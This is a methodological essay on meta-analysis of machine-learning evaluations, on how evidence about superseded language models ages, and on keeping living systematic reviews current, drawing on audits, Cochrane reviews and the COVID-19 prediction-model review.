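Ignoring the correlation can make a weak result look convincing. If the 20 papers find an average gain of 2 points, and each has a standard error of 3, a team that treats them as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 3.3. The correct interval is −2.3 to 6.3.

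The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and reviewers rarely know the true value. It also depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Most reviewers want conclusions that reach beyond one benchmark, but someone who cares only about that benchmark can treat its questions as fixed, and chance in which questions it contains then no longer counts as error.

The overlap can be very large. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?*, collected 18,127 results from 1,737 papers. They limited the collection to four commercial models, and GPT-4 alone accounts for 69% of the results. Those GPT-4 results are much stronger evidence about GPT-4 than about language models in general.

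Multilevel models are a partial remedy. A three-level model treats result *i* from experiment *j* as

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = μ + *u<sub>j</sub>* + *w<sub>ij</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*

Here μ is the overall average, *u<sub>j</sub>* is what all results from experiment *j* have in common, *w<sub>ij</sub>* is a real difference specific to one result, and *e<sub>ij</sub>* is sampling error. Ten results from one experiment don't count as ten separate experiments, because they share *u<sub>j</sub>*. Analysts often add robust variance estimation, which bases the standard error on how much whole experiments differ from one another. With many experiments, this standard error remains reliable even if the analysts guessed the correlations within an experiment wrongly.

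This works well when the overlap stays inside each experiment. In machine learning, papers also overlap with each other, since one paper may use five benchmarks that each appear in dozens of others. The team can add terms for the benchmark and the model, but with only four models it can't estimate well how much results vary between models.

### Human-AI teams

The most complete meta-analyses in this area concern people who work with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The researchers also needed standard deviations. When a paper didn't report them, they calculated them from confidence intervals, asked its authors or read values off graphs.

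The meta-analysis used a three-level model with robust variance estimation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). I² for the second comparison was 97.7%, partly because the effect depended on whether people or the AI were better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made performance worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to either situation.

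The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found the same pattern, with a *g* of 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone or AI alone. Almost none of the papers were in the earlier analysis, so this is a real replication.

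The −0.35 estimate is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included the AI alone, and leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the estimate to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment has probably been lucky, so using the higher score sets the baseline too high. The estimate of 0.53 may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger effects.

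The main model treats experiments as independent even if they used the same AI system. Many probably did, so the confidence intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about generative AI in general.

Explanations for why results vary across studies have been less stable than the averages. In the 2024 analysis, neither having the AI explain its answers nor dividing the work between people and AI made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, both were associated with larger gains over people alone. The technology may have changed, or the larger sample may have revealed existing effects. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and rightly call the results exploratory.

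### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with answering directly, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as following an algorithm), 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

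This design takes each gain from a comparison within one paper, which cancels out many differences between papers. But the averages don't account for precision, so a comparison on 100 questions can count as much as one on 10,000. The design also can't give a proper confidence interval for the average gain.

Sprague and colleagues therefore ran their own test on 14 models and 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. They also found that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which likely explains the pattern. Their experiment supports the claim that the method helps mainly with maths and logic better than the 110 papers do, because they controlled the prompts and reported results for every model.

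Park and colleagues later reached the same conclusion from their much larger collection. They compared results only when they came from the same table and used the same model, dataset, measure and number of worked examples in the prompt. Their collection draws on arXiv papers from 2023 and 2024, probably including many that Sprague and colleagues used, so the two conclusions probably rest partly on the same evidence. Half of their 18,127 records also lack the number of worked examples, and 30% lack the prompting method.

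### Pruning, where pooling failed

Blalock and colleagues gathered 81 papers to find out which pruning method gives the best trade-off between size and accuracy, but they could not answer the question. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 of them. More than a quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter compared it with just one.

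The measures were inconsistent too. In some papers, "pruned 80%" meant that 80% of the network had been removed, and in others that 80% remained. For one well-known network, AlexNet, the reported number of operations needed to process an image ranged from 371 million to 1,500 million. Results for a single pruning method varied across training settings almost as much as they varied between methods.

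The literature did support some broad conclusions. Pruning can shrink a network considerably with little loss of accuracy, and many methods beat removing parts at random, at least when they remove much of the network. These effects are large enough to show up even in messy comparisons, but the differences in accuracy between good methods were often well under one percentage point.

Three years later, *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) still found unclear standards for fair comparison and several papers with badly chosen training settings. The 2026 pruning papers described above show that some of these problems persist, but they are too few to show how common the problems are.

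### Alternatives to pooling

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety, but chose not to pool the results. They said the studies' benchmarks, assumptions about attackers and methods of judging answers were too different to "support a meaningful pooled effect estimate". For example, a 40% success rate on an attack's first attempt measures something different from a 40% success rate within 100 attempts.

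They used structured comparison instead. For each claim, they asked whether several studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, whether later work had narrowed or contradicted it, and which features of the experiments could explain any disagreement. Rezaee also refused to average the results of four studies of how performance improves with scale, because no two measured the same quantity over the same range against the same baseline.

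McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, point out that if studies are too diverse for a meta-analysis, the same objection applies to any other summary of them. Reviewers who summarize in prose can also easily give a favourite study too much attention. McKenzie and Brennan recommend showing every result in a table, and reporting the median and range of the effects when only the standard errors are missing.

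*Component Replacement in LLM Agents (2026)* shows how to organise such a table. It gives each comparison its own record, with the baseline, model, tasks, number of repetitions, any measure of uncertainty and where the numbers appear in the source. One study can have several records. A reader can then see when a long list of results comes from only a few studies.

Another alternative is to count how many studies favour each side. Reviewers often do this by counting statistically significant results, which McKenzie and Brennan call unacceptable. Suppose a method works, but each study is so small that it has only a 30% chance of a significant result. With 10 studies, the chance that most are significant is about 5%. With 50, it falls to about 0.1%, so adding studies makes reviewers more likely to conclude wrongly that the method doesn't work.

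They do accept counting the direction of each result, with any gain counted for the method and any loss against it, if the papers report nothing better. This ignores the size of the effects and of the studies, and it fails when the results are dependent. *RAZOR* (2026) reports that its pruning method beat an older one in all 36 comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of that would be one in 69 billion. But the comparisons come from two models at two levels of pruning, all on the same set of tasks, and the paper warns that reusing these tasks doesn't replicate the result.

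Publication bias distorts the count further, because authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones.

The best alternative for comparing methods is usually to rerun them all under one protocol. Blalock and colleagues built ShrinkBench, software for doing this, and pruned over 800 networks. One method consistently beat another on one network but consistently lost to it on a second. Methods that gave the best accuracy for a given size were not the best for a given speed. Averaging the published results could not have revealed these differences reliably. More recently, *Small LLMs* (2026) ran several pruning methods with one documented training recipe and compared the pruned models with small models trained from scratch on the same total amount of text.

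A common protocol has its own biases. The team may implement a method badly or choose settings that favour another, and Blalock and colleagues say their versions were only inspired by existing methods. The results also apply only to the models and tasks tested. Still, readers can see and change those choices, which they can't do with 81 papers that each made different ones.

### When pooling is sound

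| Question | Pool published results? |
|---|---|
| Does an AI assistant help people do a task better? | Yes, because experiments usually have separate participants and often report standard deviations |
| Does a prompting method raise accuracy on maths problems? | Yes, if each paper tests the model with and without it, and the papers cover many models and benchmarks |
| How accurate is one model version on one benchmark? | Yes, if the prompts, scoring and number of attempts match |
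| How often do attacks on language models succeed? | Only for the same kind of attack, number of attempts and method of judging success |
| Which of 30 methods is best? | No, rerun them |

The safest quantity to pool is a difference measured within each paper. Raw scores from different papers mix the effect of a method with the effects of the prompt, the scoring and the model. Using the difference within each paper removes much of those other effects, but not any bias from a weak baseline.

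If I² is high, the team should report a prediction interval next to the average, and a separate average for any group it named in its protocol. It should also repeat the analysis with one result per benchmark and model. If the conclusion no longer holds, it depended on counting the same evidence many times.

The protocol should set out which comparisons the team will pool, and how similar they must be, before anyone extracts the numbers.

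## Results about models that have since been replaced

Even a sound average can describe systems that readers can no longer use. This is seldom a problem with drugs, and when manufacturers revise a treatment, as they do with flu vaccines for most seasons, they announce the change.

A language model's name is a weak guide to what researchers tested. "ChatGPT" is a product that has run on many models since 2022. More specific names can also mislead. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, cites tests in which the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within three months. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, notes that Anthropic could route requests for Claude Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered its safeguards. Once a developer withdraws a model, researchers can no longer repeat tests on it.

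### Model age and claim currency

Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency. Model age is the time between the release of a study's newest model and the study's appearance. Claim currency is how far the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models and tools have changed. A reviewer can calculate model age from two dates, but assessing claim currency takes judgement because it depends on what the study concludes.

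Iacono gives the example "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", which will stay true if the researchers ran the experiment properly. "Large language models achieve 68%" covers every model, including those released since, so a newer model can make it false even if the experiment was faultless.

### How old the tested models are

Four audits from 2026 measured how far research lags behind the models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, collected 1,845 publications from January 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other or with a standard. About 77% concerned health. For each publication, Gabashvili calculated how old the newest tested model was on the day of publication. The median age was 246 days in 2023, 482 in 2024, 557 in 2025 and 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because ChatGPT had only appeared in November 2022, so its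 models could not yet be very old.

By 2026, among publications whose model had a known successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. The median model age in the health papers was 14.2 months, the same as Kim and colleagues found in a separate set of 5,343 medical papers.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, took 11,628 records from PubMed, the main medical index, and calculated a lag for the 5,775 that named a suitable model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (18 months) in mid-2026. The true lag is probably longer, because their software identified only the model family and they assumed that each study had used the newest version available when it was published.

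Iacono read 40 papers and preprints, chosen for variety, so the median age of 281 days is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Only seven of the 40 identified the exact model version they tested, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured capability because age in days doesn't show how much better the newer models are. For their audit, which they posted in May and revised in September, they screened 112,303 records and found 18,574 evaluations of language models in medicine, law, education, coding, science and other fields. They scored the models on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For 12,668 papers, they compared the best model in the paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.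 The median gap was 10.45 points, or about ten months of progress, since the best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year. Some of the gap comes from testing a cheap model when a stronger one from the same family was available.

The median gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of testing. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84, which is also roughly the gap that readers face on publication day.

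Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52. This figure isn't just a corrected version of the 10.45, because authors who report dates may also choose better models. The papers with readable full text also came disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was unusually small in 2024.

Vague model names add more uncertainty. Gringras and Salahshoor counted the bare name "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they instead assumed the best OpenAI model that ChatGPT offered at the time, the median gap for the whole sample fell to 2.21 points. It was 7.49 points when they left out every paper that used the bare name. The typical paper was behind the frontier under every assumption, but the gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 15 points.

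| Audit | Sample | Measure | Typical result | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 papers in several fields | Capability gap when tested | Median 10.45 points | Widening by 4.07 points a year |
| Iacono | 40 papers and preprints | Age of newest model at publication | Median 281 days | Not measured |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records | Time from the newest family release to publication | Mean 6.08 quarters in mid-2026 | Widening |
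| Gabashvili | 1,845 publications, mostly on health | Age of newest model at publication | Median 474 days | Rising until 2025, then level |

### Why the trends differ

Gabashvili's median fell slightly in 2026, but the oldest models in the sample kept getting older. A tenth of the publications tested models more than 996 days old in 2025 and more than 1,295 days old in 2026. An increase in the age of the oldest models raises the mean, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues used for their trend, without changing the median. Suppose three studies test models aged 300, 550 and 800 days in one year, and three others test models aged 300, 530 and 1,300 days in the next. The median falls from 550 to 530, but the mean rises from 550 to 710.

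Gabashvili also changed sources during the period. Nearly all the records from 2023 and 2024 came from earlier systematic reviews, and nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches. The change probably doesn't explain the levelling off, since the medians for papers from new searches alone were 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026.

The capability gap could widen even if model age stayed the same, because an 18-month delay leaves a larger gap when models improve faster. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap grew by 4.07 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5, which implies that the models in papers improved by roughly 8 points a year. The 4.07 figure is a straight-line average for the whole period, so it can't show whether the gap's growth slowed at the end.

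A model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter, so the average age of the models studied rises unless researchers switch to newer families. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept to the 2023 mix of families. It actually grew by 0.329, so switching offset 56% of that growth (1 − 0.329/0.753).

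### Where the delay comes from

Most of the delay between a model's release and the publication of results about it comes before submission. Gabashvili found submission dates for about a third of the journal articles. In this group, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Of the 494 articles in the group that were published after a successor's release, 80.6% were also submitted after it. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share published after a successor's release would have fallen only from 92% to 74%.

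The models tested in preprints were newer, with a median age of 218 days at posting. After adjusting for the year and how the records were found, Gabashvili estimated that models in preprints were 109 days younger than those in manuscripts submitted to journals (95% confidence interval 66 to 152). Peer review can't explain the difference, because model age in the journal manuscripts was measured at submission.

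The difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis that also adjusted for the model tested. This is only weak evidence against the difference, because the model's age depends largely on which model it is and the year of the paper. The other audits found a difference in the same direction. In Iacono's sample, the median age was 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 2.91 points for arXiv papers and 12.63 points for journal articles.

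These comparisons involve different studies by different people, so they don't show that posting a preprint makes a study more current. Iacono found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were about 455 to 722 days old.

Still, the figures support the earlier argument that leaving out preprints makes a review less current. The 109 days don't include the months a team saves by reading a study before a journal publishes it.

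The most rigorous studies may test the most outdated models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models 4.6 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did, after adjusting for publication date. They attribute the difference to the choice of model rather than the length of the research, because it disappeared among studies of model families still receiving new versions.

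That argument is weak. Their method gives every study that names only "Claude" the release date of the newest Claude available at publication. A trial and a preprint published in the same quarter therefore get the same lag, even if the trial used a version two years older. A slow trial could also begin with a current model family and finish after the developer had abandoned that family. But their advice to design trials so that researchers can replace the model is sensible whichever explanation is right.

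### What a review adds

A systematic review adds its own delay to that of the studies it covers. Suppose the newest model in each study is on average 15 months old when the study is published, the studies appeared on average 12 months before the team's search, and the team publishes its review 12 months after the search. Those models are then 39 months old on average when the review appears. Medical reviews, including Cochrane's, also take months to get from search to publication, but the drugs they evaluate don't change in that time.

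This sum works for means but not always for medians. Suppose three studies use models that are 100, 300 and 800 days old at submission, and the studies are published 400, 100 and 150 days later. The medians are 300 and 150, which add up to 450. But the models are 500, 400 and 950 days old at publication, so their median age is 500. A review team can avoid the problem by calculating each model's age on the day the team submits the review.

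The same delay may matter more for newer models. Trišović followed 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them, and defined a model's lifespan as how long its yearly use in research stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have 46% (0.77³) of the earlier model's lifespan.

The trend may be somewhat exaggerated. The data end in 2025, so a model released in 2023 had only three yearly counts, and the calculation excluded models whose use was still rising. A recent model that stays in use for a long time would therefore have been hard to detect.

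### Why an old result can still be right

One objection to these measurements is that age doesn't make a result wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Gabashvili points out that a successor's release doesn't show that the older model was worse at the task, or that anyone had stopped using it. A hospital that runs an older model needs evidence about that model, and a careful study of it is more useful than a rushed test of its replacement.

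Reviewers shouldn't exclude studies because the models are old, or count a model's age as a risk of bias. Age can limit whether a result applies to other models, but it doesn't make the result wrong for the model tested. Medical reviewers who use GRADE, a common system for rating the certainty of evidence, can lower the rating for "indirectness" when the patients or treatments in the trials differ from those in the review's question. Machine learning reviewers can treat a model's age as a form of indirectness.

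The objection defends the experiment but doesn't justify a sweeping conclusion drawn from it. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year. Before comparing such conclusions, a review team needs to restate them as conclusions about the models tested.

### Which claims age fastest

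Iacono proposes sorting claims by how sensitive they are to new models. Nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would sort them the same way, but the categories are useful.

| Kind of claim | Example | What can make it outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking or current ability | "AI cannot fix most software bugs" | One new model, or better tools |
| Behaviour of a product | How often a chatbot refuses requests | A change to the product, even with the same model |
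| Error pattern or mechanism | Why a model fails on long problems | A new way of training or using models |
| Effect on people | Whether students learn more with a chatbot | A large change in ability or design |

Rankings of models and claims that AI can't do something go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and that GPT-5 solved 74.9%. GPT-5 came out about 15 months after GPT-4o, a gap close to the median model age in Gabashvili's sample. The two tests used different prompts and tools, and the benchmark has the faults described earlier. But a typical paper that used GPT-4o's score to conclude that AI can't fix most software bugs could have been out of date when it appeared.

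Claims that AI can do something usually last longer than claims that it can't. A sound demonstration shows that at least one system had the ability, and later models usually keep it. But a failure is evidence only about one model with particular prompts and tools, so somebody may disprove the broader claim that AI can't do the task by using the same model with different prompts or tools.

It is harder to predict whether findings about error patterns and mechanisms will apply to newer models. Sprague and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps mainly with maths and logic may hold for many models. But many newer models reason before they answer without being asked, so users can no longer rely on the gains reported in older papers to predict how much asking for written reasoning will help.

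Effects on people often change more slowly, because trust, learning and office routines depend only partly on the model. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found that the effect of combining people and AI depended on which was better alone, and this pattern may last for years. The overall average is less durable, because it depends on how often the AI is better, which changes as models improve.

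### What papers should report

A reviewer can't judge results about a replaced model without knowing what the researchers tested and when. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI.

| Group | Items |
|---|---|
| Identity | Exact model version; provider and means of access; dates of the test |
| Comparison | Why the authors chose this model over others in its family; whether the claim concerns the best models, widely used ones or only this kind; what the model was compared with |
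| Settings | Whether reasoning was on; how much reasoning was allowed; tools and search; surrounding software; prompts |
| Interpretation | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusion matches the evidence |

They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the scope of the claim or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Their separate specification requires the exact version and the test date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two lists. The test date is more useful to systematic reviewers than the declared scope, because they can judge a claim's scope from the paper's wording but can't recover a missing date. Different assumptions about dates moved the audit's own median from 3.83 to 14.84 points.

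Current reporting falls far short of either list. Of the full papers on models with a reasoning setting, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found version details in half of the randomised trials that named a model, but they searched only titles and abstracts, so some others may have given the details in their methods sections.

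Iacono also proposes that authors add a note when a journal accepts their paper, listing relevant new models and the conclusions those models might affect. For important claims that are likely to change, authors would choose a small set of cases in advance and rerun them on a successor model. They would publish the new results separately, with a date, and leave the original analysis unchanged.

A small rerun can be enough to overturn a claim, but not to establish a precise new one. Suppose an old model solved 20% of a set of problems and its successor solves 15 of 20 randomly chosen ones. The 95% confidence interval for the successor's success rate is about 53% to 89%. The whole interval is well above 20%, but it is much too wide to rank the successor against a rival that solves 70%. If the authors choose only hard problems, the result doesn't estimate the overall success rate.

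Review teams can put most of these items on their data extraction form. If a paper gives no test date, the team can record a range. The final test must have taken place between the release of the newest model in the paper and the first public version that reports that test's results. If the model came out on March 1 and the preprint on September 1, the date is known to within six months. Recording that range is better than assuming the same delay for every paper.

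## Keeping a review up to date

Medical reviews go out of date too, because researchers keep running new trials even when the drug stays the same. The reviews are also slow to produce. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that Cochrane's reviews of treatments took a median of 25.6 months from protocol to publication. Of 8,141 such reviews, 63% were never updated, and the median time to an update for the rest was 57.3 months.

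A review that has not been updated may still be right, since there may be no new trials to add. But *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, within two years of publication, 23% of reviews lack evidence that could change their conclusions. In *Updating Systematic Reviews*, a 2010 survey of organisations that work on medical reviews, 71 of 101 said they had known a review was out of date but lacked the money, staff or time to update it.

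### How a living systematic review works

Living systematic reviews, which teams keep updating as new evidence appears, date from 2014. They use the same methods as ordinary reviews, but the protocol must also cover decisions such as how often to search, what will trigger an update and when to stop.

Some teams publish updates at fixed intervals. Others search every month but publish a full update only when new evidence could change their conclusions. Suppose the zinc team finds a small new trial in which zinc made no difference, with a standard error of 2 days. Adding it would lower the average benefit only from 1.2 days to 1.1, so the team logs the trial and waits. A month later it finds a larger trial, with a standard error of 0.5 days, in which people taking zinc recovered 0.2 days later than the others. The average benefit falls to 0.6 days, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to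 1.2. The evidence now suggests that zinc may have no benefit, so the team publishes a full update.

Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, recommend this kind of test. Their Cochrane review is about whether e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. They also consider an update when a study could change the certainty of the evidence, or is the first to cover a new group, such as pregnant women, or a new type of device.

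A machine learning team could use similar triggers, such as the first sound result on a new kind of model. It should also update the review when an important paper is withdrawn or someone finds serious faults in a benchmark. The release of a new model shouldn't trigger an update by itself, because there is nothing to add until someone tests the model.

Testing for significance at every update raises the chance of a false positive. If a treatment has no effect and the team tests at the usual 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Natarajan and colleagues describe several corrections, and reviewers use trial sequential analysis most often. A correction matters most when a significant result would end the review or settle a decision. A team that only reports the best current estimate may not need one.

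When to stop updating a review depends on its question. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, planned to end their review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms when the estimates became stable or the question stopped mattering. The medical journal *The BMJ* sets a two-year limit, after which the editors and authors decide whether to continue.

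Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024), in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, add four items to the PRISMA checklist:

- L1: the schedule or triggers for searching each source and for the later steps, and any plan for ending the living mode
- L2: changes to the methods since the last version, and whether the team applied them to studies already in the review
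- L3: changes to the results, including which studies the team added or reclassified
- L4: the authors of each version and what each of them did

Authors also put the word "living" and a version number in the title. Between versions, they post a notice of whether the review is still active and whether the team has found new studies. According to PRISMA's website, the extension also applies to living reviews of subjects other than health treatments.

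Authors also state whether they have updated the data and risk-of-bias ratings for studies already in the review. This is especially useful for machine learning because a new audit of a benchmark, like the one of SWE-Bench Pro, can change those ratings even if the search finds no new papers.

### Why most living reviews stop

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, checked all 25 of these reviews in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four more than once. Six of the reviews included a plan for updates every four to six months, but only one was updated on schedule.

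De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 reviews of treatment or prevention with a comprehensive list of trials that Australian researchers kept for national guidelines. Of the 241 trials that fitted the reviews' criteria, 119 were missing. Only one of those had been available when the reviewers last searched, while 49 came out between a review's submission and its publication, and 69 came out later. The searches had therefore worked well, but the teams hadn't repeated them or published the results.

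Publication was also slow, taking a median of 152 days from the search. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. The paper partly attributes this to changes in Cochrane's editorial process.

The reviews' conclusions may still have been right despite the missing trials, and most of the review authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed thought their conclusions were still current. But readers had no easy way to check, because only one of the 20 reviews still officially living gave them access to studies found after publication. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews.

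The six authors interviewed had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews. Besides editorial delays, they mentioned lost funding, the return of their normal work as the emergency passed, and the burden of screening. One team retired its review of diagnostic tests because most new studies were poor; its author said "people are just doing the same stuff all over again". Six interviews are a small sample, but Turner and McDonald helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

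Other surveys found similar problems. Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, found 76 living reviews published up to April 2021, with a median of two publications each. That count includes protocols, so a review with two publications may never have been updated. However, many of these reviews were about COVID-19 and were less than a year old. Natarajan and colleagues cite a finding that is harder to excuse, which is that 42% of the reviews with a set schedule had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None of the 76 had a notice of retirement.

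Heron and colleagues found that 34 of 97 living reviews on COVID-19 had been updated at least once by November 2022. Seven of the nine reviews from the first half of 2020 had been updated, but only seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021. The newer reviews had had less time, but all 22 were more than 16 months old.

The e-cigarette review shows that a team can sustain regular updates. Butler and colleagues completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates. Searches of the main databases run automatically, and the team screens the results within a week. Three core members meet weekly, and the charity Cancer Research UK funds the work. The team posts new findings every month, so readers don't have to wait for a full update. The review's question is also manageable, and few relevant trials existed when the review began.

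Larger living reviews are possible with enough institutional support. The Pan American Health Organization updated its review of COVID-19 treatments 48 times, according to Natarajan and colleagues. The review grew from 44 studies to 924 randomised trials.

### A living review in a flood of preprints

*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is the closest medical precedent for a living review of machine learning. In early 2020, researchers began posting large numbers of models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting which patients would become seriously ill. Many used machine learning, and many appeared first as preprints. Wynants and colleagues published their review in *The BMJ* in April 2020 and updated it four times.

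| Search up to | Titles screened so far | Studies included | Models and validations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2020 | 4,909 | 51 | 66 |
| July 1, 2020 | 37,421 | 169 | 232 |
| February 17, 2021 | 126,978 | 412 | 731 |

The July figures come from the third update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. A validation here is a test of an existing model on new patients.

The search became less efficient as it grew. In April 2020, the team found one eligible study for every 96 titles. For the final update, it screened 89,566 new records to find 243 studies, or one for every 369. It used software to discard some of the irrelevant records, and about 50 people helped extract the data.

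The team also had to narrow the review. It stopped adding new preprints from the third update, and in the fourth it dropped diagnostic models because tests for the virus had become widely available. Even so, the journal accepted the final version in July 2022, 17 months after the last search. Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't an up-to-date list of models.

The updates improved the advice to doctors. In the first update, Wynants and colleagues rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none. By the final version, 29 of the 606 entries on predicting illness had a low risk of bias, and the team named eight models worth testing further. However, 22 of those 29 entries came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre.

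Most of the team's work went into studies that could not support a decision, since 545 of the 606 entries had a high risk of bias. A machine learning team could avoid some of this work by setting a minimum standard in its protocol, such as a comparison with a properly tuned baseline. It would list every study but fully extract and appraise only those that met the standard. The standard should apply equally to preprints and published papers. If the team excludes preprints to save time, as Wynants and colleagues did, the review will be less up to date, which undermines part of the reason for keeping a living review.

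### Living resources about AI

In 2020, particle physicists began a living list of machine learning papers in their field. *A Living Review of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (Feickert and Nachman, 2021) explains that anyone could propose a paper through a public code repository, and software then rebuilt the list automatically. The Living Review was a catalogue rather than a systematic review. Feickert and Nachman sorted the papers by topic but did not appraise them, and warned that listing a paper did not endorse it.

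In August 2026, Krause, Winterhalder and colleagues announced in *The Living Guide of Machine Learning for Particle Physics* (2026) that they could no longer sustain the list. They froze it at over 4,000 papers, covering the literature up to June 1, 2026. The list had grown by about 200 papers in its first year, but by the end it was growing by that many every few months, and the maintainers were missing more and more new papers. More than 40 people had contributed, and they only had to list and classify papers. A full systematic review of the same literature would have been much more work.

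The list also had no numbered versions until the end, which made it hard to cite. Of 318 works that cited it in a physics database, 217 cited only the 2021 article, which never changed. *Machine Learning* (2025), a chapter in a physics reference work, gives the list's size as "more than 1,800 references". That count was probably old, since it is less than half the maintainers' figure from a few months later.

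In its replacement, the Living Guide, named researchers write each section, choose the papers and explain why they matter, without aiming for complete coverage. Each section is dated, and each regular release has its own permanent identifier. Krause and colleagues argue that search tools have made papers easy to find, so newcomers mainly need to know which ones to read first. That is a good reason for the change, but the result is a narrative review with careful version records. The most popular methods may also get the most attention, because sections depend on volunteers.

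*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a living database, based at MIT, that collects risks instead of experiments. It contains 1,725 risks taken from 74 existing classifications. An entry records that someone has named a risk, but the number of entries doesn't measure how likely or serious that risk is.

The repository has been updated less often than planned. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) promised an update every quarter in 2025, but the site's index lists only two for that year, in April and December. The December update added nine classifications and about 200 risk categories (*Repository Update*, 2025). This is still a better record than most of Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews have, though adding a classification takes less work than appraising an experiment.

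Other projects publish new editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February, about a year after the first report. Its team published two shorter updates in between, in October and November 2025. Invited experts write the report, and its chair has final responsibility for the content. A report produced this way can cover a broad subject and give policymakers a clearly dated account, but the choice of evidence depends on the experts' judgement.

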